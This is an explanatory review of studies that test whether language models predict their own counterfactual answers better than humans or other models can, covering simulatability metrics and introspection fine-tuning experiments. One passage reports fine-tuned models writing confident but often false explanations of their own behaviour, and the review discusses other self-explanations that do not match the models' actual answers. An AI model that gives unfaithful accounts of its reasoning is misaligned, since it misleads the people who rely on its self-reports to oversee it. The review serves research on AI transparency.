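# Self-simulation and other-simulation: does a language model predict its own counterfactual answers better than others can?

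## The question and how it can be tested

A language model is a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. In self-simulation, the model predicts its own behaviour, while in other-simulation a different model or a person predicts it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that behavioural tests cover only a small fraction of the situations a deployed model may meet, and a developer who cannot test a situation may want to ask the model what it would do there. The model's answer deserves more weight than an outsider's prediction only if the model predicts itself better than outsiders can.

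For example, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave language models short medical descriptions and asked whether each patient had heart disease. One patient was a man between 40 and 50 with non-anginal chest pain (pain that does not fit the usual pattern of heart trouble), normal cholesterol, normal blood pressure and a normal resting ECG. The model answered no. It mainly cited the type of pain and the absence of pain during exercise, and added that male sex and middle age kept the risk from being very low. The test is to predict whether the model would change its answer if the man were over 60 and everything else stayed the same. A predictor can use the model's explanation, which treats age as a minor consideration, or general medical knowledge, which gives age rather more weight. In the paper's opening illustration, the model gives different diagnoses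 to two patients who differ only in age.

The target is the model whose answers are being predicted, and a self-explanation is the set of reasons it writes for its own answer. The altered description is a counterfactual input, which is a changed version of an input that the target has already answered. The reader (called a predictor or simulator in some papers) is whoever makes the prediction, and may be a human, another model or the target itself. A prediction is correct if it matches the target's actual answer to the counterfactual input, regardless of the patient's real condition. A cardiologist who diagnoses every patient correctly could therefore be a poor reader of a model that diagnoses badly. For this reason, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told their human participants to predict what a "robot" would answer and to set aside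 their own view of the correct answer.

### Four measurements

An experimenter can vary who the reader is, and can show the explanation or withhold it. Crossing these two choices gives four cells.

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone else reads** | What an outsider can guess from the original input, the target's answer and the change | What the outsider can guess after also reading the target's reasons |
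| **The target reads** | What the target can predict from the same material, plus anything it gains from being the target | Whether the target's own reasons add to what it could predict already |

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally (2026)* defines the two columns formally. Let x be the original input, y the target's answer to it, e the explanation and x′ the counterfactual input. The same reader predicts the target's answer to x′ from x, y and x′ in one column, and from x, y, e and x′ in the other. Only e differs, so any change in accuracy comes from it.

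The left-hand column matters because a reader can predict some of the target's answers without an explanation. The reader has seen the target answer a very similar question, and it knows something about hearts and perhaps about how language models tend to answer. In experiments by Mayne and colleagues, where every question had two possible answers and random guessing would be right half the time, five reading models averaged between 64 and 75 per cent accuracy without any explanation, depending on the target. Accuracy with the explanation therefore reflects both what the reader learned from the text and what it could have worked out anyway.

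The mixture can even reverse a ranking. Without explanations, readers correctly predicted Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, 74.6 per cent of the time and Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, 71.2 per cent of the time. With each model's explanations, they reached 82.4 per cent on Gemini and 81.4 per cent on Qwen. Gemini ranks higher on accuracy with explanations, but Qwen's explanations added more, 10.2 percentage points compared with 7.8.

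The simplest correction is a subtraction, which gives the simulatability gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A gain of five points means something different at 60 per cent, where there are forty points left to win, from what it means at 90 per cent, where there are ten. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide by the room for improvement and call the result normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

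NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a reader's accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, the NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33, which means the explanation removed a third of the reader's errors. An NSG of 1 would mean that it removed all of them, and 0 that it made no difference. The NSG is negative if the explanation makes the reader less accurate, so a fall from 70 to 64 per cent gives −0.2. In practice even a perfect explanation falls short of 1, because a target may answer the same question differently when asked again. Mayne and colleagues sampled Qwen 3 32B repeatedly and estimated that the highest NSG any reader could reach on it was about 0.78. The measured value was 0.36.

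Both numbers depend on the reader as well as the explanation. When Hong and Roth gave the same explanations to two judging models, those written after the answer raised accuracy by an average of 0.315 for the weaker judge and 0.156 for the stronger one, which had less room to improve. Dividing by the room for improvement does not fully remove the effect. In the data of Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised accuracy from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and, on a smaller set of predictions, from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. This gives an NSG of 0.34 for the weaker reader and 0.23 for the stronger. So a target that gains less than an outsider from reading its own explanation may simply be the better reader, and checking this requires both models' scores in the left-hand column.

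Comparing the rows of the table gives the self-prediction advantage, which is the accuracy of self-simulation minus that of other-simulation when both predictors have the same information. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outsider scores 70 per cent without the explanation and 80 with it, while the target scores 76 and 82. The advantage is then six points without the explanation and two points with it. We would expect the advantage to narrow like this if the explanation stated some of the information the target already had. Comparing the target with its explanation (82) to an outsider without one (70) would give an advantage of twelve points, but it would not separate the effect of being the target from the effect of reading the explanation.

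### Which "model itself"?

In the bottom row of the table, the target is the reader. What this means would be clear for a person, but it is less clear for a language model, which is a set of numbers, its weights, that can run in any number of separate conversations at once and that further training can change. Experimenters have used three rather different things as the target.

One point of comparison is the same weights in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation with no trace of the original answer except what the experimenter pastes in. The explanation, if included, appears as text that somebody wrote. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries (2025)* describes a test that relies on this kind of separation. Researchers asked a model to find a change to an input that would flip its own verdict. They told it to imagine seeing the revised data in a new context and warned it that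 an independent instance of itself would do the checking. The model made the self-predictions, but the overall results hardly changed. The predictions visible in its reasoning were often wrong, though this observation is anecdotal.

A reader in a fresh context may not know that it is reading its own output. Four of the five readers used by Mayne and colleagues were also among their eighteen targets, but the prompts described the target as a doctor or an analyst whose reasoning might differ from the reader's beliefs. This description was unhelpful to a model reading its own diagnosis, because its best policy would have been projection, which means answering the changed question itself and reporting that answer as its prediction. The prediction would then be right as often as the model is consistent. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, recognized that projection would make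 self-prediction trivial if they simply asked a model what it would output. They instead asked for a property of the output, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number, so that the model had to do more than answer the question.

A model can also be questioned in the same conversation where the behaviour occurred. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) do this with a follow-up turn in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, a model had misdescribed the range of a small random-number function, and they asked whether it would have described the range differently if the function's parameters had had other names. An outside model can read the same transcript, but the target reads it with the weights that produced the answer, and could at least in principle access the internal states that went with that answer. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*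 (2025) separates this case from the fresh context in an experiment on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In one condition, a model writes a sentence and then judges the temperature at which it wrote it. In another, the same model judges the temperature when given only the prompt and the finished sentence. In a third, a different model does so.

Or the reader may be the target after fine-tuning, a further round of training, on records of its own behaviour. This training changes the model's weights and its behaviour. Binder and colleagues noticed that a model they had trained to predict itself answered ordinary questions slightly differently from the original, and they had both this model and its rival predict the trained model's answers. Blandfort and Pawar treat the shift as a more serious difficulty. The training records describe the model as it was before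 training, so a model that has learned them well may be accurately describing its earlier self. Anyone reporting such a reader's accuracy has to say which of the two models it was predicting, and measure the behaviour again after the training.

### Two readings of an advantage

If the target predicts itself better than an outsider with the same material, there are two possible explanations. The target may have privileged access, a way of learning about its own states or behaviour that is unavailable to outside observers with the same public evidence. Or it may draw on a shared prior, a set of general expectations about how AI models answer, which many models hold and which fit many models. In that case, it beats this particular outsider only because the outsider applies such expectations less well.

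Binder and colleagues illustrate privileged access with Alice, who sits in class thinking about her unwell grandmother and knows it in a way that nobody watching her can. A shared prior is more like a doctor's knowledge of how doctors tend to decide, which is about as useful for predicting a colleague's decisions as for predicting the doctor's own. If the target relies on a shared prior, an outsider with an equally good grasp of how models answer should predict the target's answers as well as the target does, whereas privileged access should leave a gap that no amount of general knowledge closes. One possibility in between is that models predict themselves well merely because they predict similar models well, and each model is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models (2026)* reports a dispute over this explanation.

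### Which cells the experiments fill

Most published experiments cover only part of the table. They use different targets and tasks, so subtracting one team's figures from another's can't fill in the rest.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) brought this kind of test to free-form explanations and called it counterfactual simulatability. It covered only one cell of the table, in which outside readers see the explanation. Hong and Roth added the cell in which outside readers don't see it. Mayne and colleagues did too, and also varied the writer of the explanation, which the table leaves out. They replaced the target's explanation with one by another model that had given the same answer, and tested which helped readers more. Several of their readers were also targets, so their data include the table's bottom row, but they show it only in charts for each reader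 and did not analyse it as self-simulation. From those charts, they thought that Gemma 3 27B, as a reader, somewhat favoured explanations by Gemma models, that Gemini 3 Flash if anything did the reverse with explanations by Gemini models, and that the two OpenAI readers showed no such preference.

Binder and colleagues varied the reader and used no explanations. Their readers saw one hypothetical prompt, without an original answer, and predicted a property of the target's response to it, so this comparison fits the left-hand column only loosely. Karvonen and colleagues' main comparison fits better, because their readers saw the original conversation and a proposed change to it. Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations separately, with outside models as the only readers.

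Blandfort and Pawar showed a model the exact items on which they had measured its behavior and asked how often it would behave in a certain way. They then asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The table does not cover this comparison, but it matters for interpreting the bottom row. If the answers about AI agents in general predict the model's behavior just as well as its answers about itself, the accuracy of its self-predictions is no evidence that it used information about itself.

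## How well outside readers predict a model from its explanation

Chen and colleagues began this line of research in 2023 by asking whether an explanation gives people an accurate mental model of a system, meaning an idea of how it will answer new questions. For each counterfactual input, a reader predicts the system's answer, or declines if the material gives no basis for a prediction. Chen and colleagues define precision as the share of predictions that match the system's real answers, excluding the questions readers declined.

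In the paper's main example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. This explanation is factually sound, and a reader would expect from it that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find there, but GPT-4 said it isn't.

Annotators disagreed about when to decline to predict. One model compared two lifespans to explain why a monkey would not outlive a human. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict its answer about turtles and sharks, but others disagreed because the explanation gave no lifespan for either animal. Chen and colleagues therefore asked annotators whether the explanation logically entailed an answer. Annotators had to accept the model's claims, even false ones, and use their own common sense only to fill gaps. For example, if a model claimed that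 omnivores can use chopsticks, annotators had to predict it would say that pigs can.

This rule reduces disagreement, but it also prevents outside readers from using what else they know about the model. A reader who suspects that the model's answers won't match its claim about chopsticks still has to predict yes. Precision therefore measures how consistent the target's answers are with its explanation. An outsider who could use everything they know might predict those answers more accurately.

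The human annotators worked on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts. They judged that the model's explanation implied an answer to 53 to 59 per cent of the follow-up questions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. Their predictions were right about 77 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 per cent for GPT-4, depending on whether the model explained itself before or after answering. When Chen and colleagues forced a model to defend the answer it had rejected, the annotators followed the explanation, as instructed, and precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent.

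Chen and colleagues measured how well human and model readers agreed with each other, not how accurately they predicted the target. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On StrategyQA, kappa was 0.50 between two humans, 0.49 between GPT-4 and a human, and 0.34 between GPT-3.5 and a human. In a second task, where the target chose the more helpful of two replies to an online post, kappa was 0.27 between humans, 0.30 between GPT-4 and humans, and 0.06 between GPT-3.5 and humans. So by 2023, GPT-4's predictions from explanations agreed with a person's about as well as another person's did.

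Because of this result, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 as the only reader for the second task, so it read its own explanations as well as GPT-3.5's. For the two kinds of explanation, it predicted its own choices with 93.0 and 91.5 per cent precision, and GPT-3.5's with 86.3 and 85.2. The average difference of 6.5 points doesn't establish a self-prediction advantage, because there was no second reader on the same items and GPT-4 may be easier for any reader to predict. On StrategyQA, human readers also predicted GPT-4 more precisely than GPT-3.5, by 5.5 points.

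*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to news summaries and medical advice, where nobody could predict the exact wording of an answer. Annotators therefore read the target's new output and checked whether it contained the points that the explanation implied. The outputs contained 81 to 89 per cent of these points for summaries, but only 51 to 59 per cent for medical advice. Because the annotators checked outputs instead of predicting them, these figures do not give a baseline for self-simulation.

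### Human readers

Hong and Roth had people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanation of the original answer. They took 50 StrategyQA questions that GPT-4 had answered and paired each with seven follow-ups. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 each wrote one. The other four followed methods from linguistics: replace the key term with a related word, change a quantifier such as "all" to "some", add a background fact, or reverse an assumption with an if-clause. The readers were 28 student volunteers, most of whom often used language models. They first saw the original question, the answer and the follow-up, and later saw the same material with GPT-4's explanation. Each time they predicted yes or no, rated their confidence and wrote down their reasoning.

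One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The "robot" had answered no, and the follow-up asked whether they could if someone changed their size, shape and weight to match real pins. The instructions asked participants to predict the robot's answer, because participants who gave their own would miss the cases where GPT-4 is wrong or odd. Asking for written reasons gave a partial check on this, and the guidelines listed "I think the correct answer is yes" as a poor reason. Participants who had no idea what the robot would say may still have given their own view.

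| Follow-up question | Human accuracy without explanation (%) | With explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 |
| Assumption reversed | 36 | 40 |
| Background fact added | 76 | 82 |
| Key term replaced | 76 | 80 |
| Quantifier changed | 82 | 84 |
| All | 61.4 | 63.4 |

The explanation improved human accuracy by two points, an NSG of about 0.05. With 100 questions of each type, that is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample is small for detecting such effects. Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than the gain in accuracy justified.

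People's accuracy depended far more on the kind of question than on whether they saw an explanation. On reversed assumptions, they did worse than chance, probably because they expected the new condition to change GPT-4's answer more often than it did. Given how often answers changed across Hong and Roth's whole question set, always guessing that the target would repeat its first answer would be right about 54 per cent of the time. If the questions people were given were similar, people beat that rule by seven percentage points without an explanation and nine with one.

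Participants' written reasons show how an explanation can help or mislead. In one case, GPT-4 mentioned programmes that provide free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and a participant applied this criterion to a question about how many students have a guaranteed lunch. In another, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, and so abandoned a correct prediction.

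### Model readers on the same task

Hong and Roth also used two models as readers, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. Unlike the human participants, the models could decline to guess, and a refusal counted as an error. Counting refusals as errors inflates the apparent value of explanations. On follow-up questions that GPT-4 wrote, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 47.6 to 80.7 per cent when it was shown GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, but the share of questions it attempted also rose, from 57 to 91 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84.3 to 88.2 per cent.

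People had to guess where the models could refuse, so to compare the two we can give each refusal half a point, the average score for a coin toss. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain then shrinks from 33 points to 16, and GPT-4.1's from 15 to 7. Both models end up at about 85 per cent. The human participants scored 47 per cent on questions from the same source, though their sample was smaller and mixed two styles of explanation. Some of the models' lead may come from projection, since a language model's own answers to these questions are likely to be closer to GPT-4's than a student's would be.

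Model readers were also poor substitutes for the people in this study. On the questions that both had read, the judge made the same yes/no prediction as the human 60 per cent of the time without an explanation and 59 per cent with one, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

One of the targets was GPT-3.5, so when GPT-3.5 Turbo read its explanations, the reader and the target were nominally the same model, though the versions may have differed. The reader had a fresh context and no information that the "robot" was itself. The table compares GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.1 reading the same explanations. It covers only the five conditions in which the published figures are consistent for both readers. In the others, for at least one reader, overall accuracy does not equal the share of questions attempted multiplied by the accuracy on those questions.

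| Follow-up question and style of GPT-3.5's explanation | GPT-3.5 Turbo: attempted (%) | Correct when attempted (%) | GPT-4.1: attempted (%) | Correct when attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4, step by step | 94.0 | 75.7 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Written by GPT-4, after the answer | 86.2 | 75.0 | 84.7 | 75.0 |
| Written by Llama 3.3, step by step | 93.4 | 73.2 | 84.1 | 76.0 |
| Written by Llama 3.3, after the answer | 79.7 | 76.8 | 83.8 | 75.8 |
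| Background fact added, step by step | 83.2 | 70.6 | 94.9 | 76.9 |

These results show no sign of a self-prediction advantage. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the target, the reader of the same name was right on average on 74.3 per cent of the questions it attempted, and GPT-4.1 on 75.9 per cent. Because GPT-4.1 is the more capable model, these similar scores could hide an advantage for the target, so it helps to compare the same two readers with GPT-4 as the target. There, both scored about 88 per cent under the same five conditions. Relative to GPT-4.1, GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore did slightly worse with its namesake's explanations than with GPT-4's. The comparison is still rough, since each reader chose which questions to attempt.

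### How much depends on the outside reader

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares explanations that a target writes itself with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most affected the answer. The three targets were small open models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. To obtain attributions, the researchers altered pieces of a passage, measured how the target's output changed, and put the most influential sentence or word into a fixed template. GPT-5-mini was the main reader, and DeepSeek-R1 also read the explanations for one target, Llama 3 8B. Neither reader was a target, and no people took part.

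The table shows the change in the percentage of predictions that exactly matched Llama's answer.

| Explanation of Llama's answer | Gain for GPT-5-mini (points) | Gain for DeepSeek-R1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 3.9 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Step-by-step reasoning improved both readers' predictions the most, but the influential sentence improved GPT-5-mini's predictions four times as much as DeepSeek-R1's. After reading that sentence, the two made the same prediction for only 29 per cent of the questions. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek-R1 might have concluded that this kind of explanation hardly helps outside readers.

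These readers' prompts included the two questions and Llama's first answer, but not the passage, so an explanation that quotes or paraphrases the passage supplies some of the facts that any competent model would use to answer the follow-up. Llama's own reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points, while Qwen's reasoning improved them by 22.8 and Mistral's by 19.0. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the passage rather than about Llama in particular.

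In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) had a language model write varied follow-up questions with two possible answers. They kept only the questions on which the reader and the target disagreed, so a reader who projected its own answer onto the target would always be wrong. Even so, readers who saw the target's reasoning typically predicted about three-quarters of its answers. In two of the four datasets, with the open model gpt-oss-120b as target and Qwen3 235B as reader, the reasoning added only 1.5 points before any training. The reader predicted almost as well from the target's original answer and general knowledge alone. These questions would be unfair for testing a self-prediction advantage, because the selection removes every question on which projection would have helped the outsider but leaves the target free to project.

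Reading an explanation can even make a stronger reader's predictions less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether explanations of unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations helped five outside models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predict the target models. The targets' original explanations did not improve prediction. Explanations from fine-tuned versions of the targets helped the weak readers but hurt the strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often false. A reader who can already predict the target fairly well has more correct predictions that a false claim could change.

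No published study appears to have given the target, another model and human readers the same explanation and asked them all to predict the same answers. Hong and Roth came close, with people and two other models reading GPT-4's explanations, but GPT-4 did not read them. Without such a study, the fair comparison for a self-simulating model is with the strongest outside model that researchers can run on the same questions. Beating the students' 63 per cent would show very little, since GPT-3.5 Turbo could probably have done it too.

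## Training one model on itself and another on the same record

An outside model may predict a target badly simply because it has seen little of the target's behaviour. Binder and colleagues addressed this by training the outside model on a long record of the target's answers and training the target on a matching record. They released the study in October 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Later studies reuse the design. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which are all more than two years old. Tests on newer models have given mixed results.

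### How the test works

The readers see only hypothetical questions, without explanations. In one item, the prompt lists Laos, Peru and Fiji and asks for the next country. There is no right answer, so different models tend to give different ones. In the paper's example, the target answers "Togo" when asked directly. In a separate conversation, the reader sees the same list and a hypothetical question: if you were asked this, what would be the second character of your response? The correct prediction is "o". Other items ask for the first word of the answer, whether a number would be odd or even, whether the answer would be one of two named options, or whether the target would pick the more wealth-seeking of two business decisions.

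The questions ask for a property of the answer so that the target can't just answer the prompt as usual. The reader also has to reply immediately, without written reasoning, because a model that could first write "Togo" would only have to read off the second letter.

With Llama as the target and GPT-4o as the outsider, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The experimenters put prompts from six datasets to Llama directly, at temperature 0, where it gives its most likely answer, and work out the properties of each answer.
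2. They fine-tune Llama on about 30,000 hypothetical questions paired with the correct properties. The result is the self-trained model, which the paper calls M1.
3. They record M1's answers afresh, since the training has shifted its behaviour, and fine-tune GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about M1. The result is the cross-trained model, M2.
4. Both models predict properties of M1's answers to prompts from six other datasets.

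The training prompts include unfinished Wikipedia sentences, lists of countries and colours, and school science questions. The test prompts include unfinished story sentences, lists of animals and exam questions. The properties are the same in both sets. A model that does well has therefore applied a skill to new prompts, but it hasn't been tested on a new kind of question about itself.

Binder and colleagues say that a model knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. The experiment only approximates this definition, because the outsiders received examples of the target's behaviour instead of its full training data, and Llama is weaker than GPT-4o when it is the outsider for that model. When Binder, Chua and colleagues summarized the study on an online forum in *LLMs can learn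 about themselves by introspection*, a commenter objected that a whole model is in a sense derived from its training data, so no fact about it could meet the definition. They replied that a model also depends on the random values its weights start from, and that in practice they test whether a capable outsider fails.

### The advantage

| Target | Self-trained target (%) | Cross-trained outsider (%) | Advantage (points) |
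|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 70B) | 12.8 |
| GPT-4 | 48.6 | 34.9 (GPT-4o) | 13.7 |

The first two rows are the most important because each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. If GPT-4o had just been worse at this unusual task, or if the training settings had suited it badly, Llama should have been better at predicting both models.

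GPT-3.5 is an exception. Its advantage over outsiders was only 0.8 points, and on new prompts from the training datasets it had none. Binder and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was too weak to work out an answer and then a property of that answer without writing anything down.

None of the models predicted well before training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent, Llama's from 26.4 to 48.5 and GPT-3.5's from 16.3 to 37.3. Some of this rise probably has little to do with self-knowledge, because the untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and each refusal counted as an error. Refusals don't affect the comparison between self-trained and cross-trained models, because both almost always complied.

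To test whether GPT-4o needed more examples than Llama to predict Llama's behaviour, Binder and colleagues trained it on between 1,000 and 30,000 records of that behaviour. Its accuracy was 30.8 per cent with 1,000 records, rose to 35.2 per cent with 10,000 and then levelled off. With 30,000 records it scored 35.1 per cent, compared with 31.8 in the main experiment, so the gap to Llama's 48.5 may be nearer to 13 points than 17.

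A commenter on the forum post suspected that wording held the cross-trained models back, because they had learned about another model's behaviour from questions addressed to "you". The conference version of the paper includes a test in which the questions to GPT-4o refer to "another model" instead. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 rose from 34.9 to 35.7 per cent, still far below the 48.6 per cent GPT-4 achieved when predicting itself.

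A simple rule, such as repeating the last item of a list, also doesn't seem to explain the gap, since a capable outsider should pick up such a rule from the records. The same commenter suggested a further check: having a single model much stronger than all the others predict every target. The experiment included no such model, so it didn't test how well a much stronger outsider would do.

### Internal simulation

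A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token takes one forward pass, a single run through the network's layers from first to last. Binder and colleagues suggest that the self-trained models carry out two steps in one pass. Suppose the model is given the prompt "Near the summits of Mount" and asked what the second character of its response would be. In their account, the earlier layers compute the word it would produce from the prompt alone, "Fuji", and the later layers extract that word's second character. The model then outputs "u" without having written "Fuji".

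The paper calls this mechanism self-simulation, but this report calls it internal simulation because "self-simulation" already has a wider meaning here. The proposal is speculation about what happens inside the models, based entirely on their behaviour.

If the proposal is right, GPT-4o has the machinery to compute its own next word after "Mount", but not the machinery to compute Llama's. Unless training on Llama's record teaches it to imitate Llama's choices, it will probably project, reporting a property of its own answer instead. A chart in the appendix of the conference paper lets us check this by showing how often each model's predictions match the behaviour of every other model, including the cross-trained models themselves.

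| Cross-trained reader | Trained on the record of | Predictions that match that model (%) | Predictions that match the reader's own answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Llama 70B | 32 | 42 |
| Llama 70B | GPT-4o | 37 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 | 38 | 47 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 42 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | 37 | 46 |
| Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 | 34 | 48 |

Every cross-trained model predicted itself better than it predicted the model it had been trained to predict, as did the three versions of GPT-3.5 that complete the set. These models are unlikely to have just been easy to predict. The version of GPT-4o trained on Llama's record predicted its own answers correctly 42 per cent of the time, while no other model predicted them correctly more than 35 per cent of the time.

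Training on the target's record helped somewhat. GPT-4o matched the self-trained Llama 32 per cent of the time after training on Llama's record, compared with 27 per cent after training on its own. Llama matched the self-trained GPT-4o 37 per cent of the time after training on GPT-4o's record, compared with 27 per cent after training on its own. But the training seems mainly to have taught each model the format of the task, which it then applied to its own answers. In one comparison, starting from the same weights as the target helped more than training on the target's behaviour. A copy of GPT-4 trained on GPT-4o's record matched the self-trained GPT-4 in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 38 per cent for GPT-4o trained on GPT-4's record.

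This helps explain the self-prediction advantage. When the target model projects, it projects onto itself, so its prediction is right whenever it extracts the property correctly and would give the same answer again. The outsider also projects, but its prediction is right only where the two models happen to agree. A later section discusses whether this advantage amounts to privileged access.

### Predictions of how often

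A target doesn't always give the same answer. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, a perfectly calibrated reader would predict "a" as the second character 70 per cent of the time and "e" 30 per cent. The training records contain only the target's most likely answer, not these frequencies. Binder and colleagues therefore took good calibration as a sign that a reader was using information from outside those records.

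They sampled answers and predictions 20 times for each prompt and measured the average distance between the two sets of probabilities. The table gives this distance in percentage points, and lower is better.

| Property | GPT-4o as target: self-trained | GPT-4o as target: cross-trained Llama | Llama as target: self-trained | Llama as target: cross-trained GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 6.2 | 22.7 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
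| Second character | 12.5 | 20.9 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| Ethical stance | 6.9 | 42.4 | 25.3 | 19.5 |
| Among named options | 11.9 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 17.0 |

The targets were better calibrated in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Llama's ethical stance (whether its choice fits a description such as "wealth-seeking"), on which the cross-trained GPT-4o was better calibrated. Training had not improved Llama's calibration on that property, since the untrained Llama scored 24.8.

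Binder and colleagues suggest that a self-trained model may simulate the whole distribution of its possible answers. A commenter on the forum post offered a simpler account, using the analogy of a black box that returns random whole numbers. You can estimate how often the last digit is 7 by running the box many times, without knowing how it works. Similarly, a model that settles on one answer each time and reports that answer's second character will produce well-calibrated predictions over 20 tries, even if no single forward pass represents the probabilities of the different answers. The commenter proposed asking a model for its three most likely answers at once. Binder and colleagues liked the idea but doubted that it would add much to their existing evidence.

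### Changing the target's behaviour

If a self-trained model had only learned a description of itself from its training records, that description should go out of date when its behaviour changes. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the self-trained GPT-4o and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary prompts, none of them hypothetical questions. This also changed GPT-4o's answers to prompts it had not been trained on. For example, when asked for the next country after France, Japan and Portugal, it had previously said Somalia and now said China. The researchers then checked whether it would predict "h", the second character of its new answer, or still predict "o".

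On prompts where the property had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time, the old behaviour 21.7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 43 per cent. The results are clearest for properties with only two possible values, where a prediction that misses the new behaviour must match the old one and random guessing would score 50 per cent. GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 76.0 per cent of the time on ethical stance and 66.4 per cent on whether the choice was among named options.

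Training can also make a model more predictable by narrowing the range of its answers. When Binder and colleagues adjusted the test prompts so that guessing the most common answer worked equally well before and after the change in behaviour, the result was almost the same, at 36.3 per cent for new behaviour and 21.3 per cent for old.

GPT-4 did at least as well. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 33.6 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 12.2 per cent. Llama's results were weaker, averaging 30.4 per cent for new behaviour and 19.5 per cent for old, but on the named-options property its predictions matched its old behaviour 69.6 per cent of the time. The percentages for GPT-3.5 are probably a mistake and are best ignored, because they are identical to those that another chart in the paper gives for GPT-3.5 before and after self-prediction training.

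At least for GPT-4o and GPT-4, this is good evidence against a memorized self-description, and it fits internal simulation well. If a model predicts its answer by internally working out what it would currently say, then changing the answer changes the prediction, with no further training on hypothetical questions. Binder and colleagues argue that another model trained on the same 1,000 answers would be unlikely to shift in the same way on new prompts, but the experiment did not include such a model. The models also lost the ability when fine-tuned on more of Claude's answers.

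### Where internal simulation should fail

A model produces one token per forward pass. To predict a property that depends on a long response, it would have to work through all or much of that response in the single pass in which it makes its prediction, and one pass probably doesn't allow enough computation for that. If models predict their own answers by simulating them internally, they should therefore do badly on properties of long responses.

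Most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, the length of a reply, or whether their review of a film would be positive. Prediction was also difficult within short responses, after the first word. The self-trained Llama correctly predicted the first word of its answer 67.3 per cent of the time, the second 12.2 per cent and the third 6.1 per cent. Its accuracy on single characters fell more gently, from 63.7 per cent for the first to 47.7 for the second and 30.0 for the third. We would expect this if the first few characters often belong to the same token. Some of the drop would occur under any mechanism, because a sentence could have gone more ways by its third word than by its first.

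As a commenter on the forum post pointed out, a model that knew it disliked violent films could predict that it would give a slasher film a bad review without composing the review. People often make such predictions about themselves. The self-trained models failed on the film review, so they apparently lacked this kind of general knowledge or did not use it. Binder and colleagues replied that they were less interested in such self-knowledge, since another model with the same observations might learn just as well that the target dislikes violent films.

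### Is it only a rephrased question?

Several commenters thought the result was less surprising than it looked. One compared it to fitting a linear and a logistic regression to each half of a dataset. The two linear models will resemble each other more than either resembles a logistic one, but nobody would call linear regression introspective for that reason.

Another commenter developed the point by suggesting that fine-tuning may teach a model to read "if you were asked for the next country, what would be the third letter of your response?" as "what is the third letter of the next country?" Answering then takes two steps of reasoning, much like naming the mother of the 42nd US president without mentioning Bill Clinton. On this view, the target needs no self-knowledge. It predicts its own answers better than the other model does because it gives the same answer to the rephrased question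 as to the original.

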